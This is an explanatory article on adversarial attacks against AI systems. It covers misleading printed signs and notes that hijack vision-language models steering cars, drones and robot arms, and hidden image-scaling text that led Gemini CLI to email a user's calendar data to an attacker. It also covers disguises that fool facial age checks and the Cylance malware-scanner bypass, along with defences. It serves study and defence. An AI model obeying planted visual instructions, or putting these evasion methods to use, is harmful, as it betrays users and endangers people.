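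Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for 29.4% of the street photographs, and the sign raised that rate by only about 25 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without one, so the sign accounts for nearly all of its failures.

SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a model chooses the text and its position together, succeeded only 6.3% of the time with GPT-4o in the landing test. Pixel-level attacks, covered in the section on image classifiers, also did worse. The researchers had full access to a third model's internals and optimised a meaningless patch against it, which succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture. Readable text seems to be an easier way to attack these models.

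For the robotic car, the team printed the signs and put them up in a university corridor, where a second small car blocked the way. The percentages are based on the model's answers to pictures from the car's position, under different lighting. The team also tested a version of the drone landing in which the simulated flight continued after each answer. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof instead of the one covered in debris. When a sign on the debris-covered roof falsely described it as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. These runs are better evidence than single pictures because the drone's height and angle kept changing as it approached.

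The driving results still count single decisions. That overstated the stop-sign sticker attack, because a car only had to detect the sign once. It may understate this one, because the car in the DriveLM test is waiting at a crossing and one wrong answer is enough to start it moving, although the next answer might stop it again.

The team tested these attacks on research systems built around two general-purpose models, not on production cars, and used just over a hundred pictures. GPT-4o is now an old model. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists similar tests of other such attacks, run in simulations, in staged physical scenes and on individual robots.

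The attack can be discreet even though people can see the signs. In the team's tests, DriveLM made the same wrong turn when the signs were in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English. A passer-by who doesn't know the language would have less reason to report the sign. A sign may also look harmless to people who understand it, because few of them would think it was addressed to a car.

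### Why the colour of a sign matters

Burbano and colleagues repeated their tests with half of the search missing. In one version they optimised the colours but didn't choose the phrase carefully, and in the other they used the good phrases in a plain design. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Test | Colours only | Wording only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
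| Aerial tracking | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| DriveLM ("proceed" only) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |

Success in the tracking test depended mostly on the wording, but in the landing test, adding the right colours to the right words nearly tripled the success rate. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the two professors who led the project, told UC Santa Cruz that the team doesn't yet understand why.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, offer a possible explanation. They rendered instructions as pictures in twelve font sizes and with ten kinds of distortion, then measured how far each picture's numerical representation was from that of the same words as text. The smaller the distance, the more often the attack worked. Across four models, the correlation was between −0.71 and −0.93, so distance accounts for roughly half to nearly nine-tenths of the variation in success.

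Colour might therefore matter because it affects how well the encoder reads the words. A sign that is easy for a person to read, such as a plain black-and-white one, need not be the best one for a model. Nobody has measured the distance for the two "Proceed" signs, so this remains a guess about that case. Balakrishnan and Mendapara also found that when they altered the pixels to bring a picture closer to its text, the models read the words better and refused less often.

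### Notes on a table of fruit

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested 20 misleading notes that they wrote without any optimisation. They took overhead photographs of a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets, and asked a model to plan a robot arm's next move, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket. Some notes imitated ordinary labels or restated the sorting rule wrongly, while others contradicted the command or were worded as messages from an operator or a safety system.

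The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The evidence is limited because the 5,670 trials consist of ten repetitions of 567 combinations, at a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, and use only 63 photographs. The trials also didn't involve a moving robot. Still, the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini, both above a quarter, are high for notes that anybody could write in a minute.

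The models followed the notes more often when the command was more explicit. Gemini followed them 21.3% of the time when simply told to put a fruit in the blue basket, and 41.2% of the time when the command also set out the full sorting rule. GPT-4o's rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8%. A fuller rule may include more details that a false note can appear to fit, much as knowing the system prompt helped the CHAI attacker.

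Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for references to the notes and found them in 99.9% of successful attacks. When attacks failed, Gemini's explanations often mentioned the note and rejected it, while GPT-4o's tended not to mention it.

GPT-4o's kind of resistance may not last. If a model is safe only because it barely registers the text in a picture, a better image encoder could remove the protection. Burbano and colleagues similarly attributed GPT-4o's greater vulnerability, compared with InternVL, to its better reading. Qwen's 5% shows that a model from 2025 can read well and still resist most plain notes, but those notes hadn't been optimised against it.

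These robot studies all used models from 2025 or earlier. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested GPT-5 and six other models. The studies are therefore a poor guide to exact rates for the leading models of late 2026.

### Agents that read screens

An AI agent that operates a browser or a desktop often works from screenshots. Its user supplies the task, but strangers write most of what appears on the screen, including advertisements, product reviews and incoming emails. An attacker can plant instructions there without the printer or good lighting that a physical sign requires, and one web page can reach every agent that visits it. If the planted instructions worked on only 1% of visits, the attacker would still hijack about 100 of every 10,000 agents that visited the page.

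Putting the text in an image also gets it past any filter that checks only typed text, but it doesn't always make the attack more effective. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed attacks worked about five times as often as the same attacks in images against GPT-4o, and about twice as often against Claude. Against Qwen3-VL and Mistral, the two worked about equally often. Because the difference varies by model, a developer who tests only typed injections would learn little about the added risk from images.

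A person watching the screen might notice an injected instruction, but only if it is visible. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits showed how to hide one in a picture that the user has looked at. The attack works because many services shrink large pictures before passing them to a model.

Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels on each side to 1,000, so that each pixel in the small picture replaces a block of 16. The simplest method copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. Someone who sets the copied pixels therefore controls the entire small picture, while a person looking at the large one sees mostly the discarded ones. Common methods instead take a weighted average, in which a few pixels in each neighbourhood still count for much more than the rest. An attacker who knows the method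 can set those pixels so that text appears only when the picture is shrunk.

Here the model correctly reads a picture that the user has never seen, unlike the classifier that mislabelled a panda as a gibbon.

In the main demonstration, a user gave an innocent-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Text hidden in the picture made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant could do this without asking because Trail of Bits used the default configuration for connecting to Zapier, an automation service, and that configuration approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size picture while the model received a smaller version. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and the companies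 may have changed these products since.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink pictures. If developers must shrink them, the company recommends showing the user exactly what the model will receive. A user who looks would then see the hidden text, but nobody is looking when an agent collects pictures by itself. The company therefore puts more weight on requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can set off a sensitive action.

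### Separating instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and a carelessly written program would pass it to the database as part of its own instructions. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send its own command separately from the user's data, so the database never executes the data.

A language model receives instructions and other input in a single sequence, and its developers have trained it to respond to the meaning of whatever is there. They can mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give those parts priority, but the marks are also input, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right wording may overcome. As later sections describe, the same weakness lets malware authors address text to AI analysts and researchers hide text for AI reviewers.

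Strict separation would also be wrong for a machine that moves around in the world, because a car that ignores every sign will eventually drive into roadworks. But obeying every sign would make the car easy to hijack. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "TURN RIGHT", which may direct a car around a roadblock, have nothing to do with its route, or have been put there by an attacker to send it off a cliff. The words are identical in all three cases, and the pixels don't show who put them up.

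One study tested how seven models responded to helpful or misleading text added to pictures. The models often read the text correctly but used it in fewer than 10% of decisions. Models with better spatial perception responded more to the text, but they followed misleading text more readily than helpful safety warnings. Six existing defences reduced the attacks, largely by making the models ignore both misleading text and useful signs.

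The same trade-off affects the defences that Samarakoon and colleagues tried. A warning in the system prompt to ignore text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second checking step was 85% to 100% effective. Covering all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack, but a robot with that defence can't read the label on a medicine bottle. These figures are probably upper limits, because the researchers tested the defences on the original 20 notes, not on notes written to get around the defences. An arrow or another symbol might also get past a filter that looks for text.

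Chang and colleagues propose a system that separates perception from decisions and has several models judge whether a visual instruction is reliable. They report that it preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. That is much better than covering up all text, but real signs far outnumber false ones. If one sign in 1,000 is false and the system wrongly ignores 5% of the real ones, it will ignore about 50 real signs for every false one it meets. Whether the defence is worth using depends on what the ignored signs were for and whether the car would have obeyed them without it.

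Authentication would help a machine that only had to obey a few known people, such as a smart speaker that might obey only the members of a household. Burbano and colleagues doubt that it can work on a public street, where a car may need to follow a handwritten sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its surroundings and task.

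A person could make that judgement for an agent about to send an email, but a car in traffic can't wait for somebody to approve each decision. In the corridor test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the robotic car ahead and warned that moving forward could cause a collision. It then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe, and told the car to proceed.

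## Facial age checks fooled by drawn moustaches and game characters

Someone taking a facial age check controls almost everything the camera sees, including the face and the lighting, and can often choose how many times to try. The checks are meant to keep children out of services for older people, so the people with the most reason to fool the system also supply the images it uses. Unlike the designers of patterns that hide people from detectors, they don't need an optimiser. Britain began requiring age checks on many sites under its Online Safety Act on 25 July 2025, and the same day a user showed how to pass one with a video-game character.

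### How a selfie becomes an age

An age estimator is usually a neural network that turns one picture of a face into a number. Developers train it on photographs of people whose ages they know. Some networks output an age directly. Others give a probability for each age group, and the software averages the groups' ages, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose a network gives a 12-year-old a 60% chance of being about 11, a 30% chance of being about 14 and a 10% chance of being about 17. The estimate is 0.6 × 11 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.1 × 17 = 12.5, which is below the minimum age of 13 on Instagram and Facebook. If make-up moves ten percentage points from age 11 to age 17, the estimate rises to 13.1 and the child passes.

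*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), explains how face recognition differs from age estimation. Face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, so it needs an earlier photograph, such as the one in a passport. An age estimator needs only the new picture, which the operator can then delete.

A *liveness check* tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. It may look for blinking, small movements and skin texture, or prompt the user to turn their head or open their mouth. Many liveness checks also look for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen.

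A system can pass the wrong person even if its liveness check works perfectly. A 12-year-old with a moustache drawn on his face should pass the liveness check because he is a living person, so only the age estimator can detect the disguise. If his adult brother sits in front of the camera instead, the age estimate may also be correct. Face recognition could detect the swap, but only if the service already had a picture of the boy.

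### A game character who opens his mouth

Players passed facial age checks using Sam Bridges, a character from *Death Stranding* who has the face of the actor Norman Reedus. According to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* (2025), a user named Dany Sterkhov first drew attention to the trick. Players pointed a phone at the game's photo mode, which let them control Sam's pose and expression. Discord's check, supplied by k-ID, asked the user to open and close their mouth, and players passed it by making Sam do so. The trick also worked on Reddit's check, supplied by Persona, which asked for head movements.

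A reporter for The Verge passed both checks within seconds but failed on Bluesky, which uses Yoti's service. Neither account explains why Bluesky's check worked. Yoti's software may have detected the screen or something unnatural about the face, but one reporter's failure is weak evidence that it would have stopped everyone.

Persona told The Verge that it had blocked "well over 99%" of these attempts. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts there were, or whether most came after Persona had adjusted its software.

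Asking for a movement is a sensible defence against a photograph or an old recording, because neither can respond. But the check treats following instructions as a sign of a live person, and a player can make a game character follow them too.

### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

Holding a game character up to a phone is a *presentation attack*, in which the attacker shows a real camera something false. In a *video-injection attack*, the attacker feeds false video into the system in place of the camera's output. A screen in front of a camera often leaves traces, such as interference patterns, odd reflections or the wrong focus. Injected video may have none of these, so the provider also has to verify that the video came from a real camera.

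Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, tested presentation and injection attacks on age checks used by adult websites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Ten of the 15 providers they found offered age estimation from a selfie. Presentation attacks got past five of the ten. One method of injecting video worked against nine providers, and another worked against seven. Game characters passed four of the ten checks, and no provider resisted every attack.

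These are counts of providers that an attack fooled at least once in the first three attempts, so they don't show how often a given attack would succeed. Yoti is one of the 15 providers, but the researchers anonymized the results, so they don't show why Bluesky's check held.

Two providers flashed a random sequence of colours on the user's screen and checked whether the face reflected them. This stopped one of the injection routes, because the face in a recording wouldn't reflect the right colours. It didn't stop the other, in which the researchers had full control of the live picture.

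*The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) points out that ordinary webcam set-ups cannot cryptographically prove where a picture came from. It also claims that modern phone cameras can, and that this makes injection impossible on them. Results from Lavermicocca and colleagues suggest that the claim about phones is too strong, because the route that worked against seven providers used a real phone. A phone's security feature doesn't help if the age check never uses it or the attacker can get around it.

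### What children say they do

Most children who get past age checks use simpler methods. The best evidence comes from Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by a British charity for children's online safety. It surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16, and their parents, between 15 September and 1 October 2025. (The report also mentions 1,000 children, but that is its description of the annual survey series.) Among these children, 32% said they had bypassed an age restriction in the previous two months, and some had used more than one method:

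| Method | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Entered a false birth date | 13% |
| Used someone else's login | 9% |
| Used someone else's device | 8% |
| Used a VPN, which can hide the user's location | 7% |
| Used someone else's ID | 6% |
| Used a random photo to pass a facial age check | 3% |

The 3% amounts to about 38 children. Only 53% of the children had recently been through any age check, and 37% of those reported a facial one, so about a fifth of the sample had taken a facial check. Very roughly, then, one in seven children who had taken a facial check had tried a random photo. The method could become more common if facial checks replace typed-in birth dates.

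The accounts of drawn moustaches come from focus groups that Internet Matters held in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents, not from the survey figures. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check "verified him as 15 years old". The report says the trick worked in multiple instances but gives no number.

The most common method is to enter a false birth date. *Response to Internet Matters report*, from the industry's trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, reasonably argues that this doesn't show that age-checking technology has failed, because a site that simply asks for a date isn't using any. Its claim that credible liveness detection should stop a drawn moustache is less convincing, because the boy was alive and in front of the camera. To reject him, the provider would need an age estimator that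 wasn't misled by the moustache, or software that looked for disguises.

Older relatives may be a bigger problem than disguises. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study, quotes a 16-year-old boy who scanned his own face when Snapchat asked his little sister to verify her age. Others described using cousins' faces or videos of someone else's scan, and one girl mentioned a person who had put on red lipstick. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had actively helped their child get around an age check, and another 9% said they had allowed it.

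The eyebrow-pencil story also lacks a comparison, since the boy might have passed without his moustache. Another 12-year-old boy in the focus groups said that Roblox, a gaming platform, had estimated his age as 15, and he didn't mention a disguise.

### Stubble, lipstick and learned shortcuts

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, compared pictures of the same children with and without make-up. They took photographs from three public collections and used simple software to add beard stubble, lipstick, eye make-up or a moustache. They then ran seven publicly available models on the pictures, with a pass mark of 13 years. Three of the models were ordinary image networks trained to estimate age, two were vision-language models adapted for the task, and two were general models simply given a written question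 about the person's age.

Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly rejected before the change and wrongly accepted after it. They also repeated the test with more realistic edits made by an image generator. These are the averages over all models and collections:

| Change | Flip rate, simple edit | Change in estimated age, simple edit | Flip rate, realistic edit |
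|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The models accepted 12.1% of the children without any changes and 28.8% with simple stubble. The simple moustache had almost no overall effect, so the study gives only weak support to the eyebrow-pencil story. But the realistic moustache worked much better, and a carefully drawn one might fall between the two.

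Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Eye make-up slightly lowered the models' average age estimate for children, yet it still got some of them accepted. A child who can see the result and try again can keep whatever make-up helps and remove the rest.

The effects varied widely between models. Stubble flipped 61.4% of the correct rejections by MiVOLO, an age-estimation network, on one collection, but at most 7.3% of those by LLaVA-1.6, a general model, on any of the three collections. Lipstick hardly affected some networks but raised another's estimates by an average of 8.6 years on one collection. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes, though the difference for the moustache was only 0.1 percentage points.

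Sarridis and colleagues attribute these failures to *learned shortcuts*, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data and are easier to learn than what the designer intended. For example, in one well-known collection of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so a network trained on it to recognise gender relies partly on hair colour.

Facial hair is a better clue to age than hair colour is to gender, because children don't grow beards. They can, however, draw them on. Suppose 30% of the adults in the training pictures have facial hair, but only one child in 10,000 does. Facial hair is then 3,000 times as common among adults as among children, so a network should treat it as near proof of adulthood. If one child in 100 draws on stubble before an age check, the ratio falls to about 30. The network still gives facial hair the same weight, because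 nobody in the training pictures had drawn it on.

The study acknowledges important limits. No real child wore make-up, and an actual age check may combine the face with other signals, such as account activity or the user's network of contacts, so nobody knows how many of these errors would get a child past a full system. The seven models are also public, and commercial age checks may do better or worse.

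### Retraining without the shortcut

If the problem comes from the training data, adding pictures of children with false stubble should help. Sarridis and colleagues left the seven networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on each network's internal features to decide only whether a face was underage. They added altered pictures to the training data, equal in number to 1% to 10% of the underage pictures.

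Trained the ordinary way with 1% altered pictures, the classifier built on MiVOLO caught only 59.2% of children under whichever change fooled it most. A method called BPA, which sorts the training pictures into clusters and gives unusual cases more weight, raised this to 93.0%. Across all seven networks, BPA's worst-case figures ranged from 89.2% to 95.6%. The features evidently already contained enough information to tell a child with stubble from an adult, but the original models used it poorly.

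The result is promising, but it resembles the early successes of adversarial training against invisible changes to images. The researchers tested the classifiers on the same four changes they had used in training. A child who found that stubble no longer worked could try drawn wrinkles or a pair of glasses. All the test pictures showed underage children, so a classifier that rejected everybody would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how many older users the new classifiers would wrongly reject.

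### Setting a safer threshold

An operator can also keep the same estimator but require a higher estimated age. A service with a minimum age of 18 might accept only people estimated to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for other proof of age. Shops do something similar when they ask young-looking customers for identification.

Assume that an estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 3 years and an average of zero. If someone of age a wears make-up that adds b years, their chance of passing a threshold T is

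P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − a − b)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. A 15-year-old without make-up is one standard deviation short of 18 and passes 16% of the time. Make-up that adds 3 years, about the average effect of simulated stubble, makes it an even bet:

| Person | Passes at 18 | Passes at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | 16% | 0.04% |
| Aged 15, make-up adds 3 years | 50% | 1% |
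| Aged 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Aged 17, make-up adds 3 years | 75% | 5% |
| Aged 22 | 91% | 16% |
| Aged 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The higher threshold stops nearly all the 15-year-olds, with or without make-up, but it also rejects 84% of 22-year-olds, who are entitled to enter.

Real estimators are less accurate than this. With a standard deviation of 3 years, the average size of an error is about 2.4 years. When Hanaoka and colleagues tested six commercial prototypes on people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the type of photograph. On photographs from immigration offices, the algorithms judged between 1.2% and 23.1% of 15-year-olds, and between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds, to be 25 or older. The bell curve predicts 0.04% and 0.4%, so it badly underestimates these errors. NIST did not measure the effect of cosmetics or disguises,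 which could raise the figures.

The same threshold also protects some groups much less than others. One of the six algorithms classified 6% of 17-year-old men from Eastern Europe as 25 or older, compared with 84% of those from West Africa.

Accuracy has improved since then. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that an algorithm Yoti submitted in September 2024 had an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.4 years, which would cut the 15-year-old's chance of passing at 18 from 16% to 10%. But reducing random error doesn't help when make-up raises the average estimate. The 15-year-old whose make-up adds 3 years would still pass half the time, because that child's average estimate is exactly 18. The 17-year-old wearing make-up would pass more often, 80% of the time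 instead of 75%.

Any age threshold is easier to get past when users can keep trying. A 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that when TikTok's software detects that she is under 18, it bans her from live streaming for ten minutes, after which she can start again. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, she would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

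The errors are only partly independent. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. His estimated age changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day's picture to the next, so trying again can help. But all six algorithms also tended to overestimate his age, which suggests that some people would pass repeatedly while others of the same age kept failing.

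For adults, a higher threshold mostly means more requests for documents. In NIST's test on the immigration photographs, the algorithms put 8% to 12% of adults aged 18 to 71 below a threshold of 25, counting every year of age equally, and 20% to 31% below a threshold of 31. Collecting their documents creates a risk that they will be stolen. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, describes how attackers broke into a customer-support system that Discord had used to handle ID uploads for age checks. They obtained government IDs, selfies and other sensitive information belonging to about 70,000 users. Discord has since moved the work to specialist age-verification companies.

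## Malware scanners persuaded by harmless content

Malware authors can leave the harmful code in a file and add content that the scanner associates with safe programs. If the scanner weighs the two against each other, enough harmless content can lead it to classify the file as safe. A child who draws on stubble before an age check is trying much the same thing, adding one sign of adulthood to a face that otherwise looks young.

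### Signatures and scores

Traditional antivirus software looks for *signatures*, which are pieces of code or data unique to a known piece of malware. The antivirus company has to analyse each new file and send its customers a new signature, and until it does, the malware may get through. Even a small edit to a malware file can stop its existing signature from matching.

A learned scanner doesn't need an exact match. BlackBerry Cylance (2019), which sold a scanner called PROTECT, explains that a parser first extracts a file's features, meaning anything about the file that software can measure, and a mathematical model then turns them into a verdict. The features may include the date in the file's header, the number of sections, and the number of operating system functions the file imports to insert code into other programs.

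Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the model inside PROTECT in more detail. It started with a list of 7,000 feature values, multiplied the list by a table of weights to get 256 new numbers, repeated this to get another 256, and combined those into a single score. The score ran from −1 for the most malicious files to +1 for the most harmless. (Cylance's chief scientist spoke of 4 million features. Skylight Cyber guessed that the company had started with a much longer list and kept the most useful ones.)

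The score depends on thousands of features, so changing one rarely matters much. When Skylight Cyber altered a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, PROTECT still gave it −0.852. The researchers claimed this already put PROTECT ahead of more than half its rivals. A learned scanner can also recognise malware that nobody has seen before. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) mentions a test, commissioned by Cylance, in which a 2015 version of its software detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

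### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could make PROTECT accept almost any malware. They had taken a copy of it apart and found that it gave enormous weight to content associated with one program that Cylance trusted. Adding some of this content to the altered Mimikatz raised its score from −0.852 to 0.9999, although all of the harmful code remained.

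The researchers tried the method on the ten most common pieces of malware on the Center for Internet Security's list for May 2019, and report that it worked on all ten. They then tested 384 malicious files from online collections. About 84% passed as harmless, and the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. A stronger version got 340 of the files (88.54%) through. They also ran some of the altered files on computers protected by PROTECT to see whether it would detect the programs' behavior, and it didn't stop them.

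Cylance had made exceptions for certain legitimate programs because, the researchers believed, its model kept mistaking them for malware. Ashkenazy told Vice that he understood why a company would do this, but he thought Cylance was wrong to let the features of trusted programs override everything else, with no second method to check the result. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, replied that PROTECT also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the learned model took precedence. He conceded that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some features.

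The company denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, reports that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in the company's own tests. The warning adds that an attacker would need little effort even at that rate. If the outcomes were independent, someone with four different pieces of malware would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

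Cylance released a fix on 21 July, three days after the announcement. The fix added checks for tampering to the parser, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to try Skylight Cyber's technique and some others on common malware. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product detected every altered file, but not how many files there were. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber said that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

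The fix probably stopped the published attack, but the CERT Coordination Center doubted it would stop new ones, since the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on the success of attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether a file's structure makes such attacks harder.

### A changed file must still run

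The structure of a program file limits what an attacker can change. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel and still have an image, but changing an arbitrary byte of malware may make it crash, which would make it useless to the attacker.

Gradients can still help an attacker, as they do with pictures, by showing which changes would move the classifier's answer furthest. But as *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains, an attack on a file's features only works if the attacker can then build a real file that has the new features. The gradient might show that a program would look safer if it imported fewer functions, for example, but the malware may need those functions to steal passwords. An attacker who copies in harmless code to gain one useful feature also gets all of that code's other features.

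Attackers usually add content to malware rather than remove it, because added content that never runs can't break the program. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) points out that research on images uses a small change to the pixels as a proxy for a change that preserves meaning. For malware, the equivalent assumption is that a malicious program with something added is still malicious. This assumption doesn't limit the size of the addition, which can be very large because the victim never reads the file.

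Attacks of this kind were effective both before and after the Cylance case. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes one that inserted content into malicious PDF documents and reduced their scores on a research scanner from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In another, researchers transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and made an evasive version of every malicious app in all four set-ups they studied.

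### Scores that additions cannot lower

If attackers mostly add things, a designer can try to build a scanner that additions can't fool. In the rest of this section, a higher score means a more suspicious file, the reverse of Cylance's scale. A classifier f is *monotonic* if

f(x + d) ≥ f(x) for every d ≥ 0

where x is the list of feature values and d is whatever the attacker adds to them. Adding features can then raise the score or leave it alone, but never lower it.

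Imagine a scanner with two features. The first, x₁, counts functions that can insert code into other programs, and the second, x₂, counts pieces of content typical of well-known safe programs. The scanner computes

s = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂

and blocks any file that scores 1 or more. The negative weight on x₂ is what makes the bypass possible, because each piece of harmless content takes half a point off the score. Changing that weight to zero makes the scanner monotonic:

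| File | x₁ | x₂ | Score, weight −0.5 | Score, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2 | 0 | 4 (blocked) | 4 (blocked) |
| The same malware with harmless content added | 2 | 8 | 0 (passed) | 4 (blocked) |
| A legitimate program | 1 | 6 | −1 (passed) | 2 (blocked) |
| Simpler malware | 1 | 0 | 2 (blocked) | 2 (blocked) |

The attack in the second row no longer works, but the scanner now blocks the legitimate program in the third. Raising the threshold to 3 would let that program through, but it would also let through the simpler malware in the last row. A positive weight on x₂ would only make the legitimate program look more like malware.

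No monotonic scanner can solve this problem using these two features. The legitimate program has every suspicious feature of the simpler malware plus some harmless ones, which is how the malware would look if its author had added harmless content. A monotonic scanner that passes the legitimate program must therefore also pass the malware. Ashkenazy expected Cylance to have a similar difficulty, because the bias towards the trusted program was meant to prevent false alarms.

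The same idea works in a neural network if none of the weights is negative and each layer's output function never falls as its input rises. Increasing an input can then never lower the network's output. Kouzemtchenko started with a network of this kind and then relaxed the restriction to recover some accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) concludes that the only way to fool a non-negative network is to remove features associated with malware, which is what a defender would want to force an attacker to do.

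The restriction can considerably reduce a scanner's detection rate. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector whose rate was about 13% lower as a result. They attribute part of the loss to the older practice of giving a scanner a fixed list of features, which makes it ignore any feature that first appears after training. In their collection of Android apps, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

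Their own detector, MalSets, deals with both problems:

1. A text encoder turns the name of each feature into a list of numbers, so the detector can use names it has never seen.
2. A small network processes each list separately.
3. For each position in the lists, the detector keeps only the largest number among all the app's features.
4. A final monotonic network turns these largest numbers into a score.

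The third step replaces the addition inside an ordinary scanner. Suppose that at one position a suspicious feature has the value 4 and eight harmless ones have −0.5 each. Their sum is 0, but the largest is still 4, however many harmless features the attacker adds. Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 30 months of apps and report that none of five families of attack ever evaded it. Under attack, it also had the highest F1 score of all the detectors they compared. (F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

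They also report that MalSets performs as well as the best detectors when nobody is attacking, so it may have avoided most of the loss in performance. It still has the problem shown in the table, which applies to any score that never falls when something is added to an app. Its advantage probably comes from making better use of the features, including new ones, so that fewer legitimate apps look like malware with something added. The tests covered only Android apps, so it is not known whether the design would do as well on Windows programs.

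### What the guarantee leaves open

With a monotonic scanner, adding content to a file is guaranteed not to lower its score, but the score may be too low from the start. New malware with few known suspicious features can pass without any disguise.

Attackers can also remove or hide features. They may compress or encrypt the harmful code so that a scanner can't read it until the program runs, or rewrite it to do the same job with different functions. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are feasible, but their guarantee doesn't cover them. Removing or hiding features takes more work than adding harmless content, because the attacker has to keep the program working.

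The guarantee also depends on which features the designer chooses. Suppose one feature is the share of a file that looks like random data, which is often a sign of encrypted code. If 400 kilobytes out of 500 look random, the share is 80%. An attacker can reduce it to 20% by adding 1,500 kilobytes of ordinary text, so the file's malware score can fall even if the classifier is monotonic in its features. Using the number of random-looking kilobytes instead would prevent this, because that number stays at 400.

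*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives designers two options. They can use any classifier with only features that an attacker would find hard to change, or a monotonic classifier with features that an attacker can only increase. It also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. So the difficult part is finding features that attackers can't lower but that still separate malware from ordinary software.

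### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Skylight Cyber had the whole model and could have used gradients to attack it. Instead, the researchers, who describe themselves as "not AI experts", looked for a bias they could exploit by hand. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that criminals work in much the same way, and that this is why security companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

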